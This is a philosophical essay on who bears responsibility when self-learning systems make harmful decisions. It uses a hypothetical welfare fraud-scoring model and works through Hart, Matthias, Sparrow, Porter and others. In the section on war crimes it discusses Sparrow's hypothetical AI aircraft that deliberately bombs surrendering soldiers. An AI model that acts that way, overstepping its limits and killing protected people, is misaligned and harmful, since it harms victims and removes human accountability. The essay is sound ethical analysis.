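# Who Is Responsible for Decisions Delegated to Self-Learning Systems

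## Delegated decisions, learning systems and the meanings of responsibility

Offices, companies and private individuals now hand many decisions about others to self-learning systems, which are computer systems that get their decision rules from data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Such systems sort job applications, help diagnose cancer and steer vehicles. Sometimes one of their decisions wrongs somebody, and it may be that no human made or foresaw it. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have argued for more than twenty years about who is responsible when this happens. They disagree about the facts, such as what the people involved could have known, and often, without noticing, about what "responsible" means.

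A hypothetical city welfare office pays benefits to 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are committing fraud. The office can't investigate everyone, so it buys a model that gives each recipient a fraud score and flags those above a cut-off. The model flags 800 of the 1,000 fraudsters (80%) and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest recipients (5%). It therefore classifies almost 95% of all recipients correctly, but only about 14% of the 5,750 people it flags are committing fraud.

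Payments to a flagged recipient stop after a week unless an employee, the reviewer, overrides the flag. The software company that built, trained and tested the model is the developer, and the welfare office is the deployer, because it uses the model under its own authority. An honest recipient whose rent money stops is an affected person. People can move between these roles. Heesen and colleagues, in *Ethik-Briefing*, a German ethics guide from 2020, mention a job-centre employee who represents the user of an AI system at work and becomes an affected person when a bank's system rates her credit.

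### Rules that nobody wrote

The office could have screened recipients with a written rule, such as flagging anyone whose declared income is more than a fifth below what their employer reports. An official would have chosen that criterion, anyone could read it, and a recipient could dispute it. To produce a learned rule, the developer collects past cases that the office marked as fraud or not fraud, then runs a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers inside the model until its scores match those verdicts as closely as possible. The developer chooses the data, the goal and the procedure, but nobody chooses the criterion. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, call such systems under-specified, meaning that they reach a goal without full instructions for reaching it, which makes their outputs less certain than those of ordinary software.

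A system may learn a criterion that no official would have dared to write down. Heesen and colleagues describe a large firm's software for pre-sorting job applications. Its training data covered the people the firm had hired over ten years, most of them men, and the model learned to treat being male as an advantage. The personnel staff who relied on it did not know this. The welfare model could have the same problem, because the past verdicts it learned from cover only people whom inspectors investigated. If inspectors used to concentrate on one district, an address there may now raise a person's score.

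Some models stay fixed after training. The same file gets the same score in March and in November, and the office runs the version that the developer tested. Error rates can still change as the recipients change, but the rule doesn't. Other models keep learning in use. The office might feed its reviewers' decisions back into the model every night, shifting the rule a little each time, so that by the summer the tests from before the launch no longer describe the model in use. The updates can also entrench mistakes. If busy reviewers let most flags stand, and the nightly update counts every flag that stood as a confirmed fraud, the false flags become training data.

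Porter, who is named first on the paper about under-specified systems, imagines a worse case in her doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021). A care home uses lifting robots that adapt their pressure and speed to each resident. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower is running outside, and for no discernible reason the robot pulls too hard and wrenches his shoulders and wrists. The robot's developers had worked with gerontologists and physical therapists, and nobody had been obviously careless. Heesen and colleagues want developers to monitor the whole development cycle and take responsibility for changes in the system. That is reasonable to ask of a company whose model stays fixed, but much more demanding when the model is learning from another organisation's staff or from care home residents.

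### Handing over a decision

A caseworker who uses a calculator decides what to calculate and what to do with the answer, whereas delegating means handing over the decision itself. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind argue that delegation involves more than splitting a job into parts, because whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. The welfare model would be a tool if reviewers investigated each case themselves and used the scores only to choose where to begin. Currently, payment stops unless someone objects, so the office has let a score change people's incomes.

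The line between the two is blurry. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisors, cites earlier research in which AI suggestions influenced what people wrote and the opinions they expressed, even though they kept the final say. A reviewer's right to override therefore doesn't show that the reviewer makes the decision. It may help to think in degrees. Porter's thesis distinguishes three kinds of machine autonomy: working without direct human intervention, without continuous oversight, or without explicit instructions. The welfare model has mainly the third kind. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little supervision, could go further on all three, for example by requesting a recipient's bank statements, writing to her and closing the case.

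Tomašev and colleagues define their form of delegation to include a transfer of responsibility and accountability, and they allow the recipient to be a machine. Porter and colleagues think a machine can receive only tasks. No legal system treats an AI system as a person, so it can't have legal duties. Nor, in their view, is it a moral agent, because it cannot choose to act differently. They add that people may talk of transferring moral duties to a system in order to escape their own. The two positions are compatible only if "responsibility" has a different sense in each.

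### What "responsible" can mean

The standard classification of those senses comes from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who published it in a 1967 article and reprinted it a year later in his book *Punishment and Responsibility*. Hart illustrates the senses with a sea captain who gets drunk every night and loses his ship with everyone else aboard, an example that Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* reproduces. As captain, he was responsible for his passengers' safety, which is role responsibility. He insisted that the winter storms were responsible for the loss, which is causal responsibility. The doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the mental capacity responsibility requires. The courts held him legally responsible for the deaths and the lost property, which is liability. Johnson adds blameworthiness, which depends on several of Hart's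 four senses, and forward-looking uses of the word.

Now suppose that the welfare model flags an honest recipient, the reviewer lets the flag stand, and she can't pay her rent. Six senses of the word apply to the case:

- Causal responsibility: the developer, the office, the reviewer and the model all have it, since each was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together sufficed to stop the payment.
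- Role responsibility: checking flags before payments stop is the reviewer's job.
- Blameworthiness: a manager who knew that most flags were false, and let them stop payments anyway to save staff time, is a fair target of blame.
- Answerability: the office owes the recipient an explanation and a justification, whether or not anyone in it was at fault.
- Liability: the office or the developer is liable if the law obliges it to compensate her or to bear a penalty.
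- Forward-looking responsibility: before the launch, the office and the developer had a duty to find out how often the model errs and to keep honest people from losing their income.

Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. Johnson gives the example of a driver who runs a stop sign because of a heart attack, and so causes the event without being to blame. She also describes a company that did everything possible to make its product safe but is still liable for a defect and must pay. Porter and colleagues likewise say that causing a harm is necessary for blame but far from sufficient, and that investigators who forget this may become afraid to use the word "cause". They cite guidance from NHS England, which runs the English health service, advising people who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word.

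Answerability is the sense of responsibility that people most often overlook. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, treats it as the basic one and faults Hart for giving too much weight to liability. For Gardner, being responsible is fundamentally being able to explain oneself, by offering either a justification or an excuse. Someone who says that the wind blew them sideways has offered neither, and has only described what happened to them as if they were an object. Gardner wasn't writing about computers, but the distinction fits the welfare office rather well. Like the remark about the wind, a printout of the entries that raised a recipient's score shows only what caused the flag. Only a person or an institution can tell her why anybody thought that such a flag was a good enough reason to stop her rent.

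### Control and knowledge

Blame has two traditional requirements, and philosophers trace both to Aristotle. *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey 2015) also places them at the core of Hart's book. The control condition requires that a person could steer what happened, and the knowledge condition requires that she could have foreseen it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates them with John, who presses a wall button in a gym and starts the treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. He probably loses it if he threw away the operating booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button, because most philosophers hold that ignorance doesn't excuse someone who is to blame for it.

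Self-learning systems make both conditions harder to meet. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions, says that a system's autonomy challenges the control condition, while its self-learning and opacity keep users, designers and manufacturers from foreseeing the consequences. Another of Porter's scenarios illustrates the loss of control. A self-driving car detects a child in the road and asks the person inside to take over when she has too little time left to respond. On the knowledge condition, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) cites American judges who used risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because its maker kept the method secret.

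How much this excuses the welfare office depends on what it had to foresee. It could have predicted from an ordinary test on old cases that the model would flag about 5% of honest people, but not that it would flag this recipient. Philosophers disagree about how specific foresight must be. Some hold that John is responsible for Mary's broken arm only if he believed that she might break it, others that it is enough if he believed that someone might get hurt. If a wrongly flagged recipient loses her flat, the looser standard is met if the office expected to harm some honest people, while the stricter one requires that somebody there thought of evictions. Under either standard, the office can know the error rates of a fixed model fairly well, but it knows less about a model that keeps learning. If nightly updates raise the share of honest people who are flagged from 5% to 8%, their number rises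 from 4,950 to 7,920, and no test from before the launch will have revealed the increase.

Control is similarly divided. The office has little control over individual scores, but it chose the cut-off and what happens to a flagged person, and it can switch the model off. One of the main disputes is whether this is enough control for blame. If it isn't, there may be a responsibility gap, which *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines as a mismatch between the responsibility our theories let us assign and the larger amount that strong intuitions call for. A stopped benefit payment can leave such a gap because we expect a person to answer for it, whereas nobody seriously expects that when a storm destroys a house.

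### Who takes the responsibility on

The word "responsibility" is ambiguous in *Law and Ethics*, a page published by Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of experts from research, business, politics and civil society. It says that when self-learning systems make decisions with a societal or ethical side, they also "take on the responsibility" for meeting the relevant requirements. It then adds that the systems can't make moral decisions of their own or judge their decisions by any moral compass. The page also notes that the systems have no legal personality, and that people can't always trace a malfunction fully to human action because the systems keep learning while in operation.

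Given Hart's distinctions, the first statement can only be about tasks. The welfare model now does work that can be fair or unfair to recipients, so the requirement of fairness applies to that work. But the model can't owe anyone fairness, justify a flag or pay compensation. Somebody else has to, and the Plattform's page doesn't settle who. It says that ethical standards therefore concern the programming and the use of the systems, which covers both the developer and the deployer but doesn't divide responsibility between them. The Plattform's guide, the *Ethik-Briefing*, says providers should include a notice in their products stating that responsibility for decisions based on algorithmic recommendations always lies with a human. In the welfare office, that human could be the reviewer, the manager who bought the model or an engineer at the software company. *Kompetent eigene Entscheidungen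 treffen?* (2020), a booklet from the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities, similarly asks whether responsibility lies with the person who selected the data, the one who programmed the algorithm or the one who failed to monitor the system well enough.

Four answers dominate the debate. The first is that for some of these harms, nobody deserves blame. It goes back to Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument that people can't fairly be held responsible for machines they no longer control. Porter's thesis defends the second, that responsibility traces back to the people who chose to delegate, even if they neither controlled nor foresaw the particular harm. On the third view, held by defenders of "meaningful human control", responsibility depends on the arrangements the office and the developer have made. People can bear it only if the system responds to the relevant human reasons and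 its behaviour can be traced to an informed person. The fourth extends responsibility beyond individuals, either to the group, because many people contributed, or, as in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2024), across a network of roles, some of which machines hold.

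## The view that no one can fairly be blamed

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from how people already divide blame between the makers and users of machines. Someone who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because no one expects candles to explode. The difference lies in the operating manual, which describes how a device will respond to its user's actions. For a candle, the manual is what everybody knows about candles. The manufacturer hands over control by supplying a manual, and the user accepts responsibility for the results by following it.

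### How learning breaks the transfer

Put as a series of steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. A manufacturer passes control of a machine to its operator by specifying what the machine will do.
3. If a machine changes its own rules while in use, the manufacturer can't specify what it will do, and the operator can't predict it.
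4. For some of what such a machine does, then, neither of them has enough control to be responsible.
5. Society won't give these machines up, because simple programs that engineers can fully check can't handle jobs like traffic control or medical diagnosis.

We therefore have to choose between blaming people unjustly and accepting that some harms have no one responsible for them.

Matthias points out that we already accept that sometimes no one can fairly be blamed. A NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. A sandstorm spoils the view, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody blames the technician, and society absorbs the loss. Self-learning systems make such cases common. An elevator system in an office tower adapts to traffic to shorten waits, but one day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses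 a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach their minimum in the long run. But the system has been changing its own settings since it went into service, and nobody at the company could have predicted or prevented that particular wait.

On this view the wait isn't even a defect. The elevators use reinforcement learning, trying different behaviours and keeping the ones that work. If a conference occupies floor 34 for a week, the system can learn only by trial and error that idle elevators should wait there, and a week later that they no longer should. Some of the trials go badly, and a developer couldn't prevent these errors without also preventing the learning. Matthias concludes that errors are a feature of such systems, and that we can no longer treat every machine error as the programmer's.

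Matthias's medical case is weaker. A program looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist to check the results. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but accepted more false alarms, so some healthy people get a frightening and expensive diagnosis. Matthias says that the programmer did the best anyone could and isn't to blame, provided that everyone knew the limitations beforehand. He may be right, but the reason has little to do with learning or unpredictability. The developers chose which kind of error to risk, and they can justify that choice. They are still answerable for it, even if they aren't to blame.

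In a footnote, Matthias considers the reply that manufacturers can predict how often their machines will go wrong. He rejects it because knowing that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance guarantees nothing about any one elevator. This is true, but blame doesn't require a guarantee. A driver who races past a school can be blamed even though he can't say which child he will hit, or whether he'll hit any. The hypothetical welfare office likewise can't say which of its flags will be false. In another footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators without a proper warning of the dangers, but he treats this as a separate point. It is the main point for anyone who wants to hold delegators responsible, because it concerns the decision to put the machine into use rather than the single error.

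The argument that no one can fairly be blamed is stronger when a model keeps learning, because even its error rate may be unknown. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the argument is less convincing for legal liability, because the law can make a blameless company pay.

### War crimes and the wish for retribution

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war and drew a different conclusion. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft was working properly and its orders were clear. It had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who acted on those reasons would be tried for war crimes, and Sparrow asks who should be tried in this case.

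The programmers built a system to make choices that they couldn't predict, so blaming them for one of those choices seems unfair. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes Sparrow on the other candidates. If we held the commanding officer responsible, officers would sometimes bear the entire responsibility for actions they couldn't control. We can't hold the machine responsible either, because we can't punish it. Sparrow thinks that a just war requires somebody who can answer for each death, and that without such a person "we treat our enemy like vermin". He concludes that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons. Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, he says, but the military pressures that favour these weapons also favour removing that human.

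Only part of this argument carries over to a benefits office, because Sparrow is discussing machines that act on something like their own beliefs, desires and values. He says that weapons which merely find their own way to a target raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. A fraud model has no aims of its own, so it is closer to a cruise missile in this respect, and only the point about unpredictability applies to it. The case against blaming the officer is also open to doubt. According to a blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre, there is no responsibility gap when people knowingly deploy a weapon that will commit war crimes, and a gap is most plausible when they don't know that it could. And if Sparrow is right that deploying such weapons is wrong, we can blame an officer for deploying one even if we can't blame her for the bombing.

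A year before the piece that quotes Sparrow, Danaher had described a narrower "retribution gap". When something terrible happens, people want someone to suffer for it because that person deserves to, but when an autonomous machine causes the harm, there may be no such person. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, reports that Danaher doesn't think mere negligence is enough to deserve retribution, so this gap can remain even when somebody was careless. Danaher also thinks, according to Königs, that people may lose trust in the law if the courts keep failing to satisfy their desire for retribution. An evicted recipient could get compensation and a manager's resignation and still feel that no one had suffered as they deserved for what happened to her.

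Königs replies that the state may punish careless people to deter others, which might also satisfy the public, and that we shouldn't cater to a desire for retribution anyway. The second point doesn't adequately answer Danaher's worry, which is about what people will in fact want. If the public can't find anyone who deserves retribution, it may settle for someone who doesn't deserve it.

### The Accountability Horizon

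Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the responsibility gap into a theorem. They model groups of people and AI agents who influence one another and jointly produce outcomes. An accountability scheme divides the responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, and a legitimate scheme has to meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Attributability: anyone who gets a share made a causal difference to the outcome.
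- Foreseeability Bound: no one's share is larger than the probability with which she could predict the outcome, given what she did and what she knew. Someone who could see a 30% chance of it gets at most 30% of the responsibility.
- Non-Vacuity: at least one member of the group gets more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies only to groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one human and one AI agent. In a hospital example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment recommender, a physician reviews the recommendation, and her updates go back to the diagnostic model. The theorem doesn't apply if influence runs in only one direction, however autonomous the machines are. The welfare office has no loop as long as its model stays fixed. If the reviewers' decisions change the model every night and the model's flags affect those decisions, the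 office has a two-member loop over any period longer than a day.

Tibebu and Shemtaga score an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other measures how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. The treatment recommender scores 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. Let A be the lowest score among the AI agents in such loops. They argue that a loop has some outcomes that nobody outside it can affect and that no member can predict with a probability above 1 − A.

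The rest is short. By the Foreseeability Bound, each member's share is at most 1 − A. By Attributability, only members can have shares. If the smallest loop has |C_min| members, their shares add up to at most |C_min| × (1 − A), whereas Completeness requires them to add up to 1. That becomes impossible as soon as A is greater than

1 − 1/|C_min|,

which is the Accountability Horizon. For a loop of two, the threshold is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If A is 0.6, each member can take at most 40%, and 20% of the responsibility is left without an owner. For a loop of three, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. At A = 0.7 each member can take at most 30%, which leaves 10% over. Audits and explanations help only if they make the machine less independent. Larger loops have higher thresholds (0.9 for ten members), since there are more members to carry shares. That is a surprising result for anyone who thinks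 that responsibility gets lost when many people are involved.

Tibebu and Shemtaga checked the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which confirms that the mathematics and the code agree, but they haven't measured the autonomy of any real system. Their claim that a legitimate scheme always exists below the threshold also assumes that the members' chances of predicting the outcome add up to at least 1. They take this assumption from a legal doctrine about causation instead of deriving it from the model.

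The limit on prediction also looks doubtful. The proof uses how much a member can learn about the outcome from her information as a ceiling on how probable the outcome can be for her. But some outcomes are nearly certain whatever she knows about the machine's workings. Anyone at the welfare office can be practically sure that the model will flag some honest person, however independent the model is.

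### Does foresight cap responsibility?

Even if the theorem holds as stated, someone who wants to hold the delegator responsible could reject the Foreseeability Bound. I expect most people would, once they see what it implies. Suppose a man puts one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger. He could predict the death with a probability of one in six. If the stranger dies, nobody would hold the man only one-sixth responsible and look for someone else to bear the rest.

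Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the bound with the principle that "ought implies can" and with proposals in tort law to scale liability to probability. The principle implies that you aren't to blame for a harm you couldn't have foreseen at all, but it doesn't imply that blame rises with foresight. The tort proposals, as they describe them, concern the probability that the defendant's action caused the harm, not the probability that she could have predicted it.

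Completeness is questionable too, because blame isn't a fixed amount that people divide among themselves. Two burglars who plan a robbery together can each be fully to blame for it. The paper itself mentions that courts can hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of an indivisible harm.

The theorem also allows AI agents to hold shares of responsibility. If they can't, as Porter and colleagues would say, the only human in a two-member loop has to carry 100% of it. The bound rules this out as soon as the model has any autonomy, so the threshold falls from 0.5 to zero. A condition that produces gaps this easily is probably not a good description of how responsibility works.

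For delegation, though, the most important limit is who counts as a member. The manager who bought the welfare model and ordered the nightly updates isn't part of the loop between model and reviewer. Tibebu and Shemtaga take the loop as given and consider outcomes that only its members can affect, so she gets no share. Yet she could have prevented all of those outcomes by not setting up the loop. The theorem is about dividing responsibility among single agents inside an arrangement, and it leaves open who answers for the arrangement. (The authors add that the impossibility disappears if it's enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.)

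Someone who thinks the delegator is responsible can therefore drop the cap and keep the ordinary knowledge condition. She then has to say how much foresight is enough, which is hard when nobody has tested the model since the spring.

### Gaps without alarm

Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps may exist but doubt that they matter. Königs gives the example of an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle and releases it without trying to find or reduce the risks. It injures bystanders. She couldn't predict what it would do, but that hardly excuses her. So a gap can arise only where everyone took due care and meant no harm. Königs objects that nobody has specified what conduct would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further, calling the concept of a responsibility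 gap defective and proposing to replace it with two more precise concepts, one about knowledge and one about control.

If gaps are limited in this way, critics seem wrong to worry that people who can't be blamed will stop being careful. Careless people can still be blamed, punished and made to pay, so they have the same incentives as before. Königs similarly answers Sparrow that an army can spare civilians and avoid disproportionate harm whether or not anyone would be responsible for a weapon's mistakes, and that it can show respect for the dead in other ways, such as with monuments. The suggestion about monuments isn't very convincing, because Sparrow says that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and they can't learn that from a monument.

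Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody. This is mostly a dispute about a word, since Königs had already said that if "gap" means a problematic absence of responsibility, he is claiming that there are no gaps. Champagne's better question is how anyone could take due care with a machine whose actions no one can foresee, but he has in mind machines with something close to free will. A welfare office can take care with its model by testing it, limiting what happens to people after a flag, and switching it off if necessary.

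Königs concedes that it's difficult to say what due care requires with a new and unpredictable technology, and the best reply to him builds on this concession. If no one knows how often an office ought to retest a model that changes every night, a careless manager will look much like a careful one, and the threat of blame won't do much to improve either. Königs also defines responsibility as being a fair target of blame or praise, which leaves out answerability, since that doesn't depend on fault.

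Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues we should welcome some responsibility gaps. A physician who can save only one of two patients still has a duty to the other, and she may regret the choice for years. People deal with such choices by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict, by accepting the guilt, or by handing the decision to someone else. But handing it over often just moves the burden, as when Facebook's content moderators look at traumatic material so that other people don't have to. A machine could make the choice without suffering from it, and nobody would carry the guilt as long as we didn't insist on finding a human to blame.

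Danaher claims this only for some cases, and a false fraud flag isn't one of them. The recipient has a right to her money and nobody has a competing right to stop it, so the flag is just a mistake. The hard choice at the welfare office is where to put the cut-off, because a higher one spares more honest people but misses more fraud. A human has to make that choice before the model can run. Danaher himself speaks of a "meta-tragedy" in the design of autonomous machines. The benefit also goes to the official, who is spared the guilt, while the affected person loses someone who could have answered her.

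In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) argue that responsibility gaps can be valuable even when no tragic choice is involved. They imagine a government that must decide who gets financial aid, using either officials or an AI system that makes the same kinds of mistakes equally often. Either way, some people won't get money they are owed. If officials decide, somebody also becomes responsible for a wrong. That can lead to blame and a guilty conscience, but they think it's bad for a person even without such effects. If your daughter and another girl were both in hospital after a fight that one of them started, you would hope that your daughter hadn't started it, even if nobody could ever find out. So the government has some reason, though perhaps not a decisive one, to prefer the AI system.

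An obvious objection is that officials also lose the credit for correct decisions. Munch and colleagues answer that avoiding wrongs may matter more than earning credit, and that automation can be better even if the two matter equally. Suppose each correct decision scores 10 points and each wrong one scores −10. Over ten decisions, officials who get four right score 40 − 60 = −20, while the machine scores zero because no one is responsible. But officials who get nine right score 90 − 10 = 80. If the two matter equally, then, the argument favours automation only where officials are wrong more often than right, and there the bad decisions are a more urgent problem than the officials' moral records.

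Munch and colleagues' argument is most vulnerable where they set aside the question of whether a government can create a responsibility gap on purpose. Suppose a government automates benefit decisions partly to keep its officials free of blame, knowing that the system will wrongly turn some people away. The government controlled that choice and could broadly foresee its results. Munch and colleagues find it plausible that such a government is at least partly responsible for what the system does. They compare it to a drunk driver who had lost control of the car by the time it crashed, but was in control when he decided to drink.

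## The view that whoever delegates must answer

Tracing means grounding responsibility for a later event in an earlier choice that led to it, and the standard example is the drunk driver. Porter points out that the driver gives up control in two ways, by getting drunk and then by deciding to drive in that state. The manager of the hypothetical welfare office made two similar choices. She bought a model whose individual scores nobody controls, and then she let those scores stop people's payments.

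The comparison is unfair to her in one respect, because getting drunk before driving is wrong whether or not anyone gets hurt, whereas buying a fraud model may have been a careful and sensible decision. If responsibility can be traced only to an earlier choice that was wrong, it can't be traced to an office that chose carefully, and careful people are the ones Matthias thinks we can't fairly hold responsible. Porter therefore needs a reason to trace responsibility to people who delegated carefully, and she finds it in the nature of delegation.

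### Three levels of one decision

Porter builds on the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who argued, at first with Filippo Santoni de Sio, that delegation explains a good deal about how people relate to machines. Di Nucci contrasts cooking a meal yourself, using whatever tools and appliances you need, with having someone cook for you, where the other person acts in your place. Porter's own example is a boss who asks her to arrange a meeting. Her boss doesn't control which room she picks, and a boss who did control it wouldn't have delegated anything. Loss of control is part of what people accept when they delegate, usually to save time or get a better result, so it is a poor excuse afterwards.

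Porter thinks that using a learned model counts as delegating to it, because nobody wrote the model's rules. A washing machine also runs without supervision, but it follows rules its makers wrote, so people merely use it.

The decision to delegate usually involves several people, whom Porter sorts into three levels. The first level is whoever hands over the task on the spot. In her self-driving car case, this is Jacinta, the passenger, who tells the car to take her to the supermarket. The second level is the regulators who approved that kind of car for that kind of road and decided how much risk was acceptable. The third level is the engineers, who choose the system's goal and data, test it, and so set limits on what it can do.

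That could cover thousands of people, so she counts only those who make the final relevant decision at their level. This excludes a computer scientist whose discovery the engineers used, and it may exclude the person who presses the button. In the care home with the lifting robots, the manager who made it policy to use them counts. By the same reasoning, the first-level delegator in the welfare office is the manager who ruled that a flag stops payments, not the reviewer, who found the arrangement already in place. The people in the software company who signed off the model are at the third level. The second level may be empty, since some fields have little regulation. In that case the manager had no outside assurance and had to find out more for herself.

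Porter looks for individuals to hold responsible. She thinks an organisation understands what it is doing only in the sense that its members do, and that a victim who hears that "the company" is responsible will still ask who decided, and why. Her framework would still work, she says, if organisations could be responsible as well. Whether they can be matters more for a public office than she suggests, because managers leave, and two years later the office may be the only party a recipient can find.

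### As if they had done it themselves

Delegation has three features, according to Porter:

- Instigation: the delegator deliberately sets the task going.
- Substitution: the system takes the place of a person who would otherwise have had to decide.
- Authorisation: it does so with the delegator's approval and in her name.

Porter argues that when people instigate something and authorise a substitute to act for them, the consequences are as attributable to them as if they had acted personally, even if they couldn't foresee or prevent the harm. Instigation alone isn't enough, so someone who organises a cricket match isn't responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious.

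The features don't apply to everyone equally. Regulators mainly authorise, while Jacinta mainly instigates. The car drives in her place, but the engineers' decisions shape how it drives, so Porter describes it as a proxy with two kinds of principal.

In the welfare office, the manager ordered that a model replace the caseworker who would have decided whether there were grounds to stop a payment, and payments now stop in the office's name. When an honest recipient can't pay her rent as a result, the manager must therefore answer for it as if she had read the file and stopped the money herself. The people who signed off on the model must answer too. The recipient doesn't need to show that any of them could have predicted that the model would flag her. Calling the outcome "attributable" to the delegators means only that other people may fairly judge them for it and ask them to justify it. Whether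 they are to blame is a further question.

Authorisation is the weakest of the three features, because permission normally has limits. A shopkeeper who sends an assistant to collect a debt hasn't authorised him to break the debtor's arm. Many unforeseen harms, such as a robot wrenching a resident's shoulders, are ones nobody would have authorised. Porter says that delegates who deliberately go beyond their instructions share the responsibility with whoever sent them. A robot can't do anything deliberately in that sense, so the delegators are the only candidates for responsibility, but that doesn't prove that they are responsible.

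A better reason to hold delegators responsible is that they chose to replace someone who could explain the decision. When a caseworker stopped a payment, the recipient could ask her why. The office then replaced the caseworker with a system that can't justify its decisions to anyone. The manager who removed the caseworker can hardly use her absence to argue that nobody owes the recipient an explanation.

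### Proxies or tools

Some people think talk of proxies is unnecessary. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the philosopher Deborah Johnson both argue that machines remain tools, and that people choose the arrangements in which they use them. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, reports Johnson's 2006 argument that a computer system carries the intentions of the people who designed its responses and put it to use, but can't be a moral agent by itself. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing today's systems with early automata and with artificial servants from legend, such as Talos and the Golem. In all of them, people gave an artificial agent limited authority and kept some means of overriding it. On this account, the ethical risk comes from people displacing their own responsibility rather than from the machine's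 autonomy.

If a fraud model is a tool, its makers and users are responsible for it much as they would be for a dishwasher that floods the flat below. Porter agrees that autonomous systems are tools. But she objects that we can use the roles of toolmaker and tool user to identify who will have to bear responsibility for an unforeseen harm, but not to explain why they deserve it when nobody was careless.

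The disagreement has few practical consequences, since nearly the same people are responsible on both views. Porter adds the regulators, but admits that her opponents could too. Still, she seems right that substitution matters. Unlike the dishwasher, the fraud model replaced someone who owed reasons to the people affected. The point about arrangements is useful on either view. Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem left out the manager who ordered the nightly updates, but Johnson and Porter would both count her among the first people to ask.

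### When the purpose must justify the risk

Porter's second step concerns blame. Anyone who delegates to a self-learning system exposes other people to risk, and she thinks that three conditions have to hold if the delegator is to escape blame for the results:

1. She wasn't negligent.
2. In assessing the risk, she considered moral questions as well as how likely and how severe the harm was. These include who bears the risk, whether they benefit and whether they can avoid it.
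3. The purpose was good enough to justify imposing the risk.

The third condition is unusual because, under it, someone who was careful and considered everybody's interests but delegated only for profit or convenience is to blame even for harms she couldn't have foreseen.

Jacinta's car hit a child because its sensors were slow to detect him in the striped shadows of trees. If she was only showing off her new car, she is partly to blame. She may not be to blame if she belongs to a car pool that cuts pollution, or if she chose the car because it is safer. The regulators are to blame if they approved such cars to show the world how advanced British technology is, but perhaps not if they wanted fewer deaths on the roads. The engineers may fail the first condition, since dappled sunlight is common and they should have tested for it.

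Now suppose the welfare office tested its model properly and knows that it will flag 4,950 honest people to catch 800 fraudsters, about six for each one. The honest people bear the risk, and they can't avoid it because they need the money. Catching fraud is a good purpose, but Porter also asks whether the system serves that purpose better than the alternatives would. The office could instead keep paying people until an investigator had looked at their files. That would take more staff, and some fraudsters would get a few extra payments, but the office could still catch the same 800. Stopping payments first mainly saves time and a limited amount of money. That hardly seems to justify cutting off thousands of honest people, so the manager is to blame for the unpaid rent. If nightly updates then raise the number of honest people flagged to 7,920, she is also to blame for the extra 2,970, although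 no test predicted them.

The verdict would change if the office kept paying people during investigations and retested the model every month, but an update still led to a distressing and pointless inquiry into an honest widow's finances. If nobody could reasonably have prevented the inquiry, Porter wouldn't blame anyone. In Porter's terms, the people who set the system up would still be responsible, and the widow could demand an explanation from them.

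### Is the standard too strict?

Porter accepts that her standard is demanding. In effect, a delegator escapes blame for the consequences of her decision only if she deserves praise for making it, so a merely acceptable decision isn't enough. Suppose Jacinta's car injures half as many pedestrians when driving itself as it would if she drove. If she drives to the shops because she enjoys driving, and has an accident despite taking every care, most people wouldn't blame her. But under Porter's test, she is to blame for the car's accidents if she lets it drive because she enjoys that, even though it is the safer driver.

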